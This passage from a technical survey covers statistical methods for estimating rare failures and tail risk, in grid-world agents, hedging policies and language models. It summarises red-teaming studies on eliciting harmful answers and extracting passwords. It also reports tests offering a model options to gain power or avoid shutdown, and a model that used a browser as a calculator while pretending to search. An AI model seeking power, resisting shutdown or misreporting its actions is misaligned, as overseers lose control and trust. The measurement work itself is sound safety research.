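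Zollo and colleagues offer a correction for developers who have unscored questions from the new users. A classifier is trained to tell old questions from new ones, and its output is used to weight each old question by how typical it is of the new users. The method keeps each old question with probability proportional to its weight, computes the bound from the questions kept, and widens it to allow for errors in the weights. The correction works only if the same question leads to the same distribution of losses for old and new users.

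They applied this to questions that testers had written to provoke harmful answers. The uncorrected bound on median toxicity was 0.00078, slightly below the actual 0.00083, so it failed. The corrected bound of 0.01541 held but was 19 times the actual value. For a median this low, the excess hardly matters. For CVaR, any widening of the band is again divided by α, so an uncertainty of 0.02 in the weights would raise the bound by as much as about 0.2 at a tail level of 10 percent. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) also reweights old losses and requires a similar allowance, with a safety margin that grows with the largest possible weight.

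Without a correction, failures can be common. Kotte used one dataset to set thresholds for when a model should answer or decline, then applied them to another dataset on which the model's average loss exceeded the target. The risk exceeded the target in 14 of 16 of these transfers. A monitor that received the correct answer after every response certified none of the 16.

Changing the prompt can break the guarantee, just as new users can. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a threshold calibrated under a standard prompt was meant to keep risk below 0.10. Risk rose to 0.203 when the model was prompted to reason step by step, and recalibrating under the new prompt lowered it to 0.067. A developer who edits a certified prompt therefore has to certify it again.

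*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) recommends calibrating separately on ordinary data and on data chosen to imitate a shift, then using the stricter of the two thresholds. This gave the fewest violations in its experiments, but the finding is post hoc and needs confirmation on other shifts. Deployment can itself cause a shift, for instance if users learn to word their requests to pass a filter. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) handles this by adjusting the threshold over successive rounds, and its guarantees extend to CVaR.

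## Language-model workflows and grid worlds: where to spend a limited test budget

The guaranteed bounds on chatbot prompts were wide because they had to hold for every possible distribution of losses. A developer who doesn't need a guarantee can instead use the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, which is usually much smaller. The developer can also work out which part of a test contributes most to the standard error and test that part more.

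### The standard error of CVaR

With the VaR as its threshold, written q here, Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for returns becomes

CVaR = q − E[max(q − R, 0)] / α

The term max(q − R, 0) is a run's shortfall, the amount by which it ends below q, or zero if it ends at or above q. Bourigault and colleagues give the example of a policy that returns 0 with probability 0.04, 0.5 with probability 0.08 and 1 with probability 0.88. At a tail level of 10 percent, the tail contains all the zeros, and returns of 0.5 fill the other 6 percentage points, so the CVaR is 0.3. The formula gives the same value. Here q is 0.5 and the mean shortfall is 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02, so the CVaR is 0.5 − 0.02/0.1 = 0.3.

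In a test of n rollouts, the mean shortfall is an ordinary average, which the formula then divides by α. For large n, this gives

standard error of CVaR = (standard deviation of the shortfall) / (α × √n)

which Hong, Hu and Liu (2014), in *Monte Carlo Methods for Value-at-Risk and Conditional Value-at-Risk*, state in the version for losses. The standard error of the mean is the standard deviation of the return divided by √n, with no α. At a tail level of 5 percent, dividing by α multiplies the error by 20.

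Policy A from the opening example returns 10 with probability 0.99 and −500 with probability 0.01, and policy B always returns 4. A's return and its shortfall each take two values 510 apart, so each has a standard deviation of about 50.7. B's results don't vary.

| 1,000 rollouts of each policy | Mean | CVaR at 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| True value for A | 4.9 | −92 |
| True value for B | 4 | 4 |
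| Gap between them | 0.9 | 96 |
| Standard error for A | 1.6 | 32 |
| Gap divided by standard error | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Chance that the test ranks them correctly | 70% | over 99.9% |

The CVaR estimate is 20 times noisier than the mean, but it separates these two policies much better because the gap between them is 107 times larger on CVaR. Each failure in the test lowers A's sample mean by 0.51 and its sample CVaR by 10.2. A single failure puts A behind B on CVaR, while it takes 12 to put A behind on the mean. A should fail about ten times in 1,000 rollouts, give or take three, so 12 or more failures are common and zero failures almost never happen. The developer would need about 28,000 rollouts to separate A and B as clearly on the mean.

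Smaller tails take more rollouts, but fewer than the factor of 1/α in the guaranteed band's width suggests. As α shrinks, fewer runs have any shortfall, so the shortfall varies less. *Efficient Black-Box Importance Sampling for VaR and CVaR Estimation* (Deo and Murthy, 2021) finds that the number of samples needed for a given relative error grows roughly in proportion to 1/α. At the same relative error, moving from a 10 percent tail to a 1 percent tail therefore takes about ten times as many rollouts, while keeping the guaranteed band at the same width takes a hundred times as many.

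The developer must estimate the standard error from the same rollouts, so the estimate is unreliable when failures are few. If A never fails in the test, all its shortfalls are zero and so is the estimated standard error. The formula also does not hold for a policy whose failure rate is very close to α, because q can then be a success in one test and a failure in the next.

### Querying single steps

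With complete rollouts, halving the standard error takes four times as many runs. Bourigault and colleagues' Tail-Influence Sampling can achieve a lower standard error with the same budget when the evaluator can start from any chosen state and sample only what happens next.

One test case is a review workflow built on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions with up to ten options. A language model answers a question and gives its confidence, from 0.1 to 0.9. It then receives the question again with its current answer and confidence, and an instruction to reconsider, challenge or verify the answer, depending on how confident it was. The prompt includes nothing else from earlier steps. Each question therefore has only 90 possible review prompts (ten answers times nine confidence levels) and one opening prompt. The evaluator can write any of these 91 prompts without waiting for a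 run to reach it.

Testing steps separately can save many runs when a failure requires several things to go wrong. Suppose a run fails only if two separate steps both go wrong, each with probability 0.01, so that one rollout in 10,000 fails. If the evaluator queries each step 1,000 times and multiplies the two observed frequencies, the estimate has a relative error of about 45 percent. Achieving the same error with complete rollouts would take almost 50,000 of them.

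The evaluator gains more from querying some steps than others. For the policy that returns 0, 0.5 or 1, moving one percentage point of probability from 0.5 to 0 lowers the CVaR from 0.3 to 0.25. Moving one point from 1 to 0.5 lowers the mean as much as the first change does, but leaves the CVaR at 0.3. Querying a step that only determines whether a run ends at 0.5 or 1 therefore improves the estimate of the mean but not of the CVaR.

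Tail-Influence Sampling finds the steps that matter as follows:

1. The evaluator queries every step equally often in a small pilot.
2. From the pilot data, the evaluator builds a provisional model of the workflow and works backwards from the last step to the distribution of total returns, which gives q.
3. For each pilot outcome, the evaluator calculates how far it would move the final CVaR. The same step can occur at several points in a run, so this calculation adds up its effects at all of them. The standard deviation of the result across outcomes is the step's tail influence.
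4. The evaluator divides the main budget in proportion to tail influence, after setting aside a small share to split evenly.
5. The evaluator makes the new queries, discards the pilot data and computes the CVaR from the new data alone.

The proportional split in the fourth step comes from survey sampling, and Jerzy Neyman published it in 1934. A step with influence σ and n queries adds about σ²/n to the squared error. Suppose two steps have influences of 1 and 3 and the budget is 100 queries. An even split gives 1/50 + 9/50 = 0.20, while a split of 25 and 75 gives the minimum, 1/25 + 9/75 = 0.16.

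That gain is small compared with the loss from a bad split. If the pilot misses the rare outcome that makes the second step important, the evaluator might give that step only five queries. The squared error is then 1/95 + 9/5 = 1.81, nine times that of the even split.

To limit this danger, Bourigault and colleagues also propose an anchored version, which averages the tail-influence shares with shares based on how often runs visit each step. Every step gets at least half of what either rule would give it, so the leading part of the squared error is at most twice that of the better rule. Anchoring can't help if both rules give the same step too small a share.

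### Results on a grid world and two review tasks

CliffWalking is a standard grid world of 4 by 12 squares in which an agent walks along the edge of a cliff to reach a goal. In the slippery version, the agent moves in the intended direction a third of the time and otherwise slips to one side. It loses one point for each step and 100 points for a fall, which also returns it to the start. Bourigault and colleagues evaluated one fixed policy over runs of 20 steps, with 149 combinations of square and action to query. The policy's true CVaR at 10 percent is about −813 points. The table compares ways of dividing 59,600 steps among the combinations, an average of 400 each.

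| How the evaluator spent the budget | Typical error, in points | Reduction in squared error with Tail-Influence Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Tail-Influence Sampling | 4.3 | – |
| By influence on the mean return | 4.8 | 18% |
| By estimated visit frequency | 5.6 | 41% |
| 2,980 complete rollouts | 8.9 | 76% |
| Evenly over all combinations | 47 | 99% |

Tail-Influence Sampling needed 32 to 45 percent as many steps as complete rollouts to reach the same accuracy. Complete rollouts were already accurate to about 1 percent of the CVaR, so the improvement matters mainly when candidate policies have similar CVaRs or each step uses a lot of resources.

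The pilot doesn't always improve on an even split of the budget. In an artificial test with ten equally visited steps, only one of which affected the tail, the method had 16 percent of the squared error of an even split at 400 queries per step. When all ten steps mattered equally, an even split was ideal, and the method had 4.3 times the error. The pilot had used a quarter of the budget, and chance differences in its scores then made the allocation of the rest uneven.

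On MMLU-Pro, small pilots caused serious failures in the method without the anchor. For runs of six calls, it did worse than an even split for two of six models, and its squared error for GLM-4-32B was 1.8 times the even split's. The anchored version had less than a tenth of the even split's error for all six models.

Bourigault and colleagues then checked whether any sensible score mixed with visit frequencies would have done as well as the tail scores. They compared the method with an otherwise identical version that used influence on the mean instead of tail influence. They also changed the scoring so that confident mistakes earned almost nothing: a wrong answer at confidence 0.9 earned 0.005 points, a wrong answer at 0.1 earned 0.405, and a right answer at 0.9 earned 0.95. Across six models and four budgets, the version with tail scores had clearly lower error in 23 of 24 settings, a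 consistent but modest advantage of 3 to 24 percent.

The anchored version made larger gains over complete rollouts on FinQA, a set of numerical questions about financial reports. A model chose among eight candidate answers and then reviewed its choice five times, and only the size of the final numerical error counted. With Phi-4-mini and 400 queries per step, the anchored version's squared error was 3.4 times lower than that of complete rollouts under an ordinary review prompt, and 2.4 times lower under a prompt that asked the model to check units and signs. With Qwen3-4B, the anchored version did worse than complete rollouts, with about twice their error at 200 queries per step. Qwen's reviews had almost the same outcome every time, so the pilot rarely included the exceptions that mattered.

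In all the language-model tests, the evaluators first recorded the model's exact probability of giving each permitted reply, then drew the replies from that record. The results therefore measure savings in queries, and savings in money or time could differ.

### When rare failures turn CVaR into a mean

On FinQA, scoring steps by their influence on the mean worked at least as well as scoring them by their influence on the tail. It was clearly better in nine of twelve settings with six calls and clearly worse in none. The improvement over rollouts for Phi-4-mini must therefore have come from querying steps separately and using each result at several points in the run. The tail score added nothing, which fits the earlier point that a policy's CVaR moves exactly with its mean if the policy falls short of its best possible return less often than α.

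The link comes from splitting the mean into the average of the tail and the average of the rest:

mean = α × CVaR + (1 − α) × average of the other runs

Let b be the best possible return. When the condition holds, every run outside the tail returns exactly b, and rearranging gives

CVaR = (mean − (1 − α) × b) / α

If a success returns 1 and a failure returns 0, and the failure rate p is below α, the mean is 1 − p and the CVaR is 1 − p/α.

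| Failure rate | Mean | CVaR at 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.8 |
| 2% | 0.98 | 0.6 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0 |

A developer with pass-or-fail results gains nothing from CVaR and can rank candidates by success rate. Below a failure rate of 5 percent, the mean and CVaR rank candidates identically. The gaps between candidates are 20 times larger under CVaR, but so are the standard errors, so CVaR doesn't separate the candidates any better. At failure rates of 5 percent and above, CVaR is zero for every candidate, and only the mean distinguishes a policy that fails 5 percent of the time from one that fails 20 percent of the time.

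This result doesn't apply to policies A and B because their best returns differ. A's higher mean adds 0.9/0.05 = 18 points to its CVaR relative to B's, but its higher best return subtracts 0.95 × 6/0.05 = 114 points, so A's CVaR is 96 points lower. The developer sees the best return in nearly every rollout, so the 114-point term has almost no sampling error, which is why CVaR separated A and B so well even though it is the noisier criterion.

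In FrozenLake, another grid world in the experiments, the agent either reaches the goal or doesn't, and the tested policy fails on 13.7 percent of runs. Its worst 5 or 10 percent of runs are all failures, which makes CVaR zero at those levels, so Bourigault and colleagues had to use a tail level of 20 percent, where CVaR is 1 − 0.137/0.2 = 0.31. At 400 queries per step, allocation by influence on the mean had 27 percent less squared error than Tail-Influence Sampling.

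The condition is strict because "failure" means any return below the maximum. The result therefore doesn't cover scores that vary from run to run even when nothing goes wrong, such as the profits of a simulated business. An evaluator can find out which case applies by comparing the two sets of shares from the pilot. Bourigault and colleagues measure the fraction of the budget that the two scores would assign to different steps, and use tail scores only if that fraction is at least 0.21. This rule chose the better method, or one about as good, in 141 of 148 cases. Four of the seven mistakes involved Qwen on FinQA, where failures were again too rare for the pilot to measure.

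### From better estimates to better choices

A more accurate estimate doesn't necessarily lead to a better choice of policy. On FinQA with three calls, Bourigault and colleagues used each method to decide which of the two review prompts had the higher CVaR. With Phi-4-mini and 200 queries per step, an even split chose wrongly in 28 percent of trials, the anchored version in 17 percent and complete rollouts in 16 percent. The prompts had CVaRs of 0.535 and 0.534 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a wrong choice made almost no difference. When the researchers tried a prompt whose CVaR was further from its rival's, all the stronger methods chose correctly nearly every time. More efficient sampling should matter most when candidates are close enough to confuse but different enough for the choice to matter.

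A developer can also save rollouts by dividing them unevenly among the candidates. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2019) adapts the successive rejects procedure, which tests the remaining candidates equally in each phase and then drops the one with the worst sample CVaR. With four candidates and 1,000 rollouts, an even split would give each candidate 250. The usual successive rejects schedule gives 158 to the first candidate dropped, 210 to the second, and 315 to each of the last two.

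This suits a search for rare failures, because a candidate that has shown no failures gets tested further. Policy A has a 20 percent chance of getting through 158 rollouts without a failure, but only a 4 percent chance of getting through 315. The procedure is weakest in the first phase, where a 5 percent tail contains only about eight rollouts, so one unlucky run can cause it to reject a good candidate.

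### Where an evaluator can't restart a run

Tail-Influence Sampling requires putting the system into a chosen state. This is easy for a grid world or a prompt with no history, but harder for an agent that has already edited files or sent messages. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) describes agents that return to earlier points in a task. Its Minesweeper and Sokoban environments can save and reload their state. The text-based simulations ALFWorld and ScienceWorld have no general way to do this, so the software has to restart the task and replay the recorded actions. Replay works only if the same actions always have the same results and everything outside the simulation can be reset.

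Newer tools make restarts possible in more settings. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) saves the complete state of a dialogue, including tools and memory, just before each reply from a simulated user, and can continue from there with a different reply. *Planarian* (2026) saves, restores and copies both the local and the remote parts of an agent's environment. After a rollback, the agent still remembers its failed attempts. This memory helps an agent at work, but an evaluator who needs independent samples from the same state would also have to reset it. No such tool can undo an order placed with a real supplier or repair a robot after a fall.

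The evaluator also needs a complete, finite list of the states a run can reach. The review workflows had one because the model could reply only with a listed answer and a confidence level. When an agent writes free text and sees its whole history, a run rarely reaches the same state twice, so the evaluator can't list the states in advance or reuse one query at several points in the run.

For free text, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids the list by working with partly written responses. At intervals, the method uses the model's internal activations to estimate how likely each response is to end in the rare event, and groups the responses by that estimate. It then copies responses in the promising groups, drops some from the crowded ones, and adjusts the weights so that each group keeps its total probability.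 If a group with total weight 0.01 grows from two responses to ten, each gets a weight of 0.001. The final estimate is unbiased for any grouping, though poor grouping makes it less precise. The evaluator needs access to the model's activations and must be able to continue a response from the middle. The method estimates the probability of a bad response, not its CVaR.

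## Language models: forecasting rare failures from a small test

The sampling methods described so far need some failures to occur during the test. Distribution-free bounds allow for failures nobody has seen, but they give no useful limit on an event as rare as one in a million. A public language model can fail even more rarely than that and still fail every day, because users send billions of queries. Developers test on only hundreds or thousands. In an example from Schwarzer and Niekum's *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts has a 99 percent chance of containing no such prompt, while ten billion prompts from users would contain about 100. By the 1/ε rule, plain sampling would need on the order of 100 million test prompts to find one, far more than developers use.

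Another approach is to measure how close each test query comes to causing a failure, then extrapolate from the closest ones. Jones, Tong and colleagues developed it at Anthropic and describe it in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025).

### A straight line through the ten highest scores

A language model that refuses a request once may comply when a user repeats it word for word. Jones and colleagues therefore give each query an elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly drawn answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Even if 1,000 test queries all produce acceptable answers, and so get the same pass-or-fail result, their elicitation probabilities may range from one in a trillion to one in a hundred.

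Let p_n be the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. It is the value-at-risk of the queries at a tail level of 1/n, with high values bad. A deployment of n queries should contain about one query at or above p_n, so p_n is a natural forecast for the worst of them. A test of m queries shows p_n directly only up to about n = m. To go further, the developer takes these steps:

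1. Convert each elicitation probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p and can take any value, so every extrapolated score converts back to a valid probability.
2. Sort the scores, and estimate the share S of all queries that score above the i-th highest as i/(m + 1).
3. Fit the line ln S = aψ + b to the ten highest scores by least squares. The slope a is negative.
4. Set S to 1/n and solve for the score, ψ_n = −(ln n + b)/a.
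5. Convert the score back to a probability, p_n = exp(−exp(−ψ_n)).

The result is a power law, in which each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln p_n by the same factor. Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. The tenfold increase in n has multiplied the exponent by two thirds, from −6 to −4. The power law then forecasts that one query in 10,000 will have an elicitation probability of at least 10^−2.67, or about 1 in 460, and that one in a million will have at least 7 percent.

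The reason for expecting a line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. By the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, if the maximum of many independent draws settles into a stable distribution after rescaling, that distribution has one of only three shapes. One of them is the Gumbel distribution, for which

P(score > x) = 1 − exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/β)) ≈ exp(−(x − μ)/β) for large x

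The logarithm of the right-hand side is (μ − x)/β, which is linear in x. The scores don't have to follow a Gumbel distribution, as long as the distribution of their maxima approaches a Gumbel distribution.

The theorem doesn't determine which of the three shapes applies. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel by analogy with the scaling laws of model training, where the logarithm of a model's error falls linearly with the logarithm of computation. They suggest that searching through more queries for the most dangerous one is a similar kind of optimization. This is a conjecture, and the case for the line depends mostly on whether its forecasts come true. The maxima of a normal distribution approach a Gumbel, but its log-survival curve still bends, so a line fitted to one part of the curve becomes inaccurate further out.

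### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiment covered 19 topics involving dangerous chemical or biological information. A language model wrote 100,000 queries on each topic, and Jones and colleagues used samples of these as the test and much larger samples to represent deployment. In most of the experiments, the unwanted behaviour was one specific harmful answer, whose probability can be computed in a single pass through the model. They compared the line, which concentrates on the highest scores, with a log-normal fit, which describes all the scores by a bell curve.

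| Quantity forecast | Average error of the line, in powers of ten | Average error of the log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability of any query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The last quantity, the chance of at least one harmful answer, is the probability of ruin for an operator who can't survive a single failure. It can be high even when each query is very unlikely to produce a harmful answer. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63 percent.

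For the worst query, the line's forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time. It was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the log-normal fit. Underestimates are the more dangerous error for a developer deciding whether to release a model. But the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the 28 percent that were off by more than a factor of ten must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these errors were small in absolute terms.

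Larger tests reduced the average error, from 2.0 powers of ten with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, reports an 86 percent success rate for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. Much of the remaining error came from chance differences in which queries were drawn for the test. Averaging the forecasts from many separate test sets halved the error in predicting the share of queries above a chosen probability, but a developer with only one test set can't do this.

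A second experiment used multiple-choice questions that offered Claude 3.5 Sonnet a misaligned option, such as gaining power or avoiding being shut down. The queries were system prompts that assigned the model different jobs and personalities. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by an average of 0.05 for the line and 0.12 for the log-normal fit. The line's advantage was smaller when no system prompt in the test had made the misaligned option the more likely choice, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. In that case, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18.

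The probability of one fixed answer is only a proxy for the probability of any harmful answer, which normally takes many samples per query to measure. Angell and colleagues used their importance sampling method to measure it with fewer samples. They estimated probabilities for 7,725 rewordings of 309 harmful questions, and the estimates for a random 30 percent accurately predicted the highest risk among the rest. However, the forecast covered a set little more than twice the size of the sample, and the random split almost certainly put rewordings of nearly every question in both groups. Rewording one question raised a model's probability of a harmful answer from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000, so a test with a single wording per question can miss most of the risk.

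### Ranking two models by their forecasts

Extrapolation can reverse a test's ranking of two models. Suppose model X has the tail from the example above, and model Y has higher elicitation probabilities in the test but a flatter line.

| One query in | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (in the test) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 1,000 (in the test) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | 1 in 760 |
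| 1 million | 7% | 1.4% |
| 1 billion | 45% | 11% |

Model X looks safer in a test of 1,000 queries but is forecast to be more dangerous at 10,000 or more. However, the forecasts differ by less than a factor of five at a million queries, and they are often off by a factor of ten or more, so the developer can't be confident that the ranking will reverse.

Jones and colleagues tested how well forecasts could choose between two models, though not for deployment. A red team, whose job is to provoke failures, had a fixed budget for queries written by either Claude 3.5 Haiku or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with each Sonnet query costing 10 to 100 times as much as a Haiku query. The team wanted the model that would produce the single most effective query. Across 223 combinations of budget, price and test size, the forecasts picked the right model 63 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for always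 picking the more frequent winner. When the true results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79 percent of the time.

Those figures are discouraging for anyone who wants to tell two similar candidates apart, since one choice in five was wrong even with a hundredfold gap. A developer choosing what to deploy would have one advantage over the red team, because putting the same queries to both candidates may cancel some of the random error that comes from the choice of queries.

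Jones and colleagues noticed another error, which doesn't cancel. Their forecasts ran slightly high, and more so the further they extrapolated. Schwarzer and Niekum trace this to the second step of the method, which fits the line as if the highest of m scores were a one-in-(m + 1) event. On a logarithmic scale, the top score is on average rarer than that, so the fit overestimates how fast scores rise. The bias is proportional to the spread of the model's highest scores, so in the table it would exaggerate the risk of model X more than that of model Y.

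### Peaks over a threshold

The forecasts above estimate how likely a bad answer is and treat all bad answers as equally bad. When losses vary in size, as financial losses do, statisticians use a related method called peaks over threshold. *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (Troop, Godin and Yu, 2021) contrasts this method with the sample CVaR, which would use only one of 1,000 test losses at a tail level of 0.1 percent. Peaks over threshold sets a lower threshold, so that more losses exceed it, and fits a curve to those losses to estimate the far tail.

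Let X be the loss in one run and u the threshold. For most common distributions, once u is high enough, the amount by which losses exceed it approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

P(X − u > y, given that X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ stretches the curve, and the shape ξ determines how heavy the tail is. If ξ is negative, losses have a maximum. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp(−y/σ), whose logarithm is a straight line, so the method of Jones and colleagues amounts to assuming ξ = 0 for their scores. For a tail level α smaller than the share of runs above u, write s = P(X > u)/α. Then

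CVaR_α = u + σ/(1 − ξ) × [1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ]

with ln s in place of (s^ξ − 1)/ξ when ξ = 0.

The factor σ/(1 − ξ) is the average excess over the threshold. It grows without limit as ξ approaches 1, and for ξ of 1 or more the CVaR is infinite. The usual sample CVaR averages a finite number of test losses, so it is always finite, even when the true CVaR is not. In that case, it tends to keep rising as the developer makes more runs.

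Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs have a loss above 10, and they exceed it by 5 on average. The CVaR at 0.1 percent then depends almost entirely on the shape of the loss distribution above 10.

| Shape ξ | CVaR at 0.1 percent |
|---|---|
| 0 | 38 |
| 0.25 | 58 |
| 0.5 | 105 |
| 0.75 | 219 |
| 1 or more | infinite |

With 100 losses above the threshold, the standard error of a fitted shape near 0.25 is about 0.125. Lowering the shape by that much gives a CVaR of 46, and raising it by the same amount gives 77. A developer could lower the threshold to include more losses, but the generalized Pareto curve may then no longer fit them, which would bias the estimate. Raising the threshold reduces that bias but leaves fewer losses to fit.

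### Two hedging policies that tie on ordinary days

Peaks over threshold can also guide training. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (Davar, Godin and Garrido, 2024) trained small policies to minimize the fitted CVaR, but its method had to recalculate the CVaR separately for every parameter. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) used one calculation for all parameters, so the method now works for neural networks.

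Pérez Mendoza and Godin trained policies to hedge an option. Its seller must pay the amount by which a share's price exceeds 140 at the end of 63 trading days. The share starts at 100, so the option usually pays nothing, but rare upward jumps can make the payout large. Each day, the policy decides how many shares to hold against that risk. The researchers trained two identical networks on the same simulated price paths to minimize CVaR at 0.1 percent, one using the sample CVaR and the other the fitted tail. They then tested both on 100,000 ordinary paths and on 3,000 extreme ones, where the payout was in the top 0.1 percent.

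| Hedging loss | Ordinary paths, sample CVaR | Ordinary paths, fitted tail | Extreme paths, sample CVaR | Extreme paths, fitted tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.31 | −1.31 | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Largest | 50.09 | 48.80 | 114.27 | 84.36 |

A developer who compared the two policies on ordinary paths would judge them tied. The fitted-tail policy's advantage of 7.46 on one path in 1,000 changes the overall mean by less than 0.01. Finding 3,000 extreme paths requires about three million paths in total, which is feasible with a market model but not with a real market. The fitted-tail policy kept its advantage when Pérez Mendoza and Godin varied the number of training paths from 50,000 to 400,000.

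The fitted-tail method looks better on the extreme paths than it does when ranked by CVaR. Both methods were meant to minimize CVaR at 0.1 percent, and in four training runs each, they reached about the same value on validation paths. The fitted-tail method got there faster and varied less between runs. Paths with the largest payouts are not necessarily those on which a policy loses most, so the extreme-path result favours the fitted-tail policy mainly for an operator worried about surges in the share price. Pérez Mendoza and Godin warn against reading that result as an equal reduction in overall risk.

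Their way of fitting the shape also hides the worst possibility. It uses the average excess Ȳ and the variance S² of the excesses:

ξ = ½ × (1 − Ȳ²/S²)

This can never reach 0.5, whatever the data. A policy whose true CVaR is infinite would still get a finite estimate.

### Failures of another kind and other users

A fitted tail extrapolates only from the failures, or near failures, in the test. Suppose one query in 100,000 belongs to a kind that makes model X misbehave 90 percent of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99 percent chance of missing that kind, and if it does, the points would lie along the same line as before. The forecast for 100,000 queries would be an elicitation probability of 1.7 percent, but there is a 63 percent chance that the deployment includes a query that elicits misbehavior 90 percent of the time. The developer could not detect this problem from the test results,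 as is also the case with failure predictors trained on earlier policies.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested forecasts on real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example with a large error, a line fitted to 250 prompts was already too low by a factor of about 60 for another 2,050. Jones and colleagues got better results, perhaps because one model wrote all their queries on a topic from the same instructions, which would make them more alike than real prompts.

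A change in users has a similar effect. In a game where the goal is to extract a password from a model through prompts, Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment from the others. The squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. They also prove that two distributions of scores can be almost identical by standard measures of distance and still have arbitrarily different worst cases once the deployment is large enough. Jones and colleagues didn't study changes in users, and their deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than their tests, whereas a deployment of a billion queries is a million times larger than a test of 1,000.

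Better curve fitting can't help if common queries provide no information about rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore fine-tune the model itself to reduce the forecast's error, repeatedly splitting a large set of prompts into a small test and a large deployment. In the password game, this cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. The reduction in leaks depended on a safeguard that blocks any training signal pushing a risk score up. In a version without the safeguard, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest leak probability rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Because a model can become more dangerous even as its forecasts improve, a developer can't choose candidates by forecast accuracy alone.

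### Predictions before a release

OpenAI predicts how often a new model will misbehave by counting failures in realistic conversations, without extrapolating. The method, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), takes conversations that users had with an earlier model, removes that model's last response and has the new model write a replacement. Automated graders then count instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI reports in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that it has already used the method to inform deployment decisions.

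Across several GPT-5 models, the method's typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5. When the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by at least that factor, the method predicted the direction of change correctly 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for OpenAI's existing tests on deliberately difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, it was more accurate than simply assuming no change in only 11 of 20 categories. Its largest error for GPT-5.4 was on a behavior in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. The error arose mainly because the test software differed from the software that served users.

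Williams and colleagues also tested whether outsiders could compare models this way. They used 100,000 WildChat conversations in place of private ones, and their predictions of which of two models would misbehave less were correct 63.9 percent of the time.

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Old conversations may also never trigger failures that depend on a new tool. For such risks, OpenAI still relies on adversarial testing and targeted analysis of the tail.

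One form of targeted analysis approaches rare failures in stages. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, sample a model's answers with a bias towards the rare event, then correct for the bias. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, search over prompts instead, which requires no access to the model's internals. They score the responses to a batch of random prompts, keep the worst fraction, generate similar prompts that score at least as badly, and repeat. If they keep the worst tenth three times and 30 percent of the final batch are failures, the estimated probability of failure is 0.1³ × 0.3, or 3 in 10,000.

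Eshra and colleagues propose this method for comparing candidates by tail risk. They applied it to 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 queries per estimate, and looked for wasteful behaviour such as extremely long answers. Their random prompts are strings of tokens generated with the help of a second language model, so the probabilities don't predict how often real users would see a failure. The estimates also changed substantially when they used a different model to generate the prompts, so a ranking of candidates under one set of prompts may not hold under another.

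## Inventory decisions: the risk added by the act of choosing

The developer estimates each candidate's tail and picks the candidate with the best estimate. Because of this selection, the winner's estimate is too optimistic on average. Repeating the whole procedure on new data may also select a different policy each time, which can make the procedure riskier than any of the policies it selects.

### The winner looks safer than it is

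Suppose a developer has 20 candidates that all behave like policy A, returning 10 on 99 percent of runs and −500 on the rest, and tests each one 100 times. Each candidate has a 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, chance of finishing its tests without a failure. About seven of the 20 should finish without one, and the chance that none does is about one in 9,000. The developer therefore almost certainly deploys a policy with a perfect test record and a true failure rate of 1 percent.

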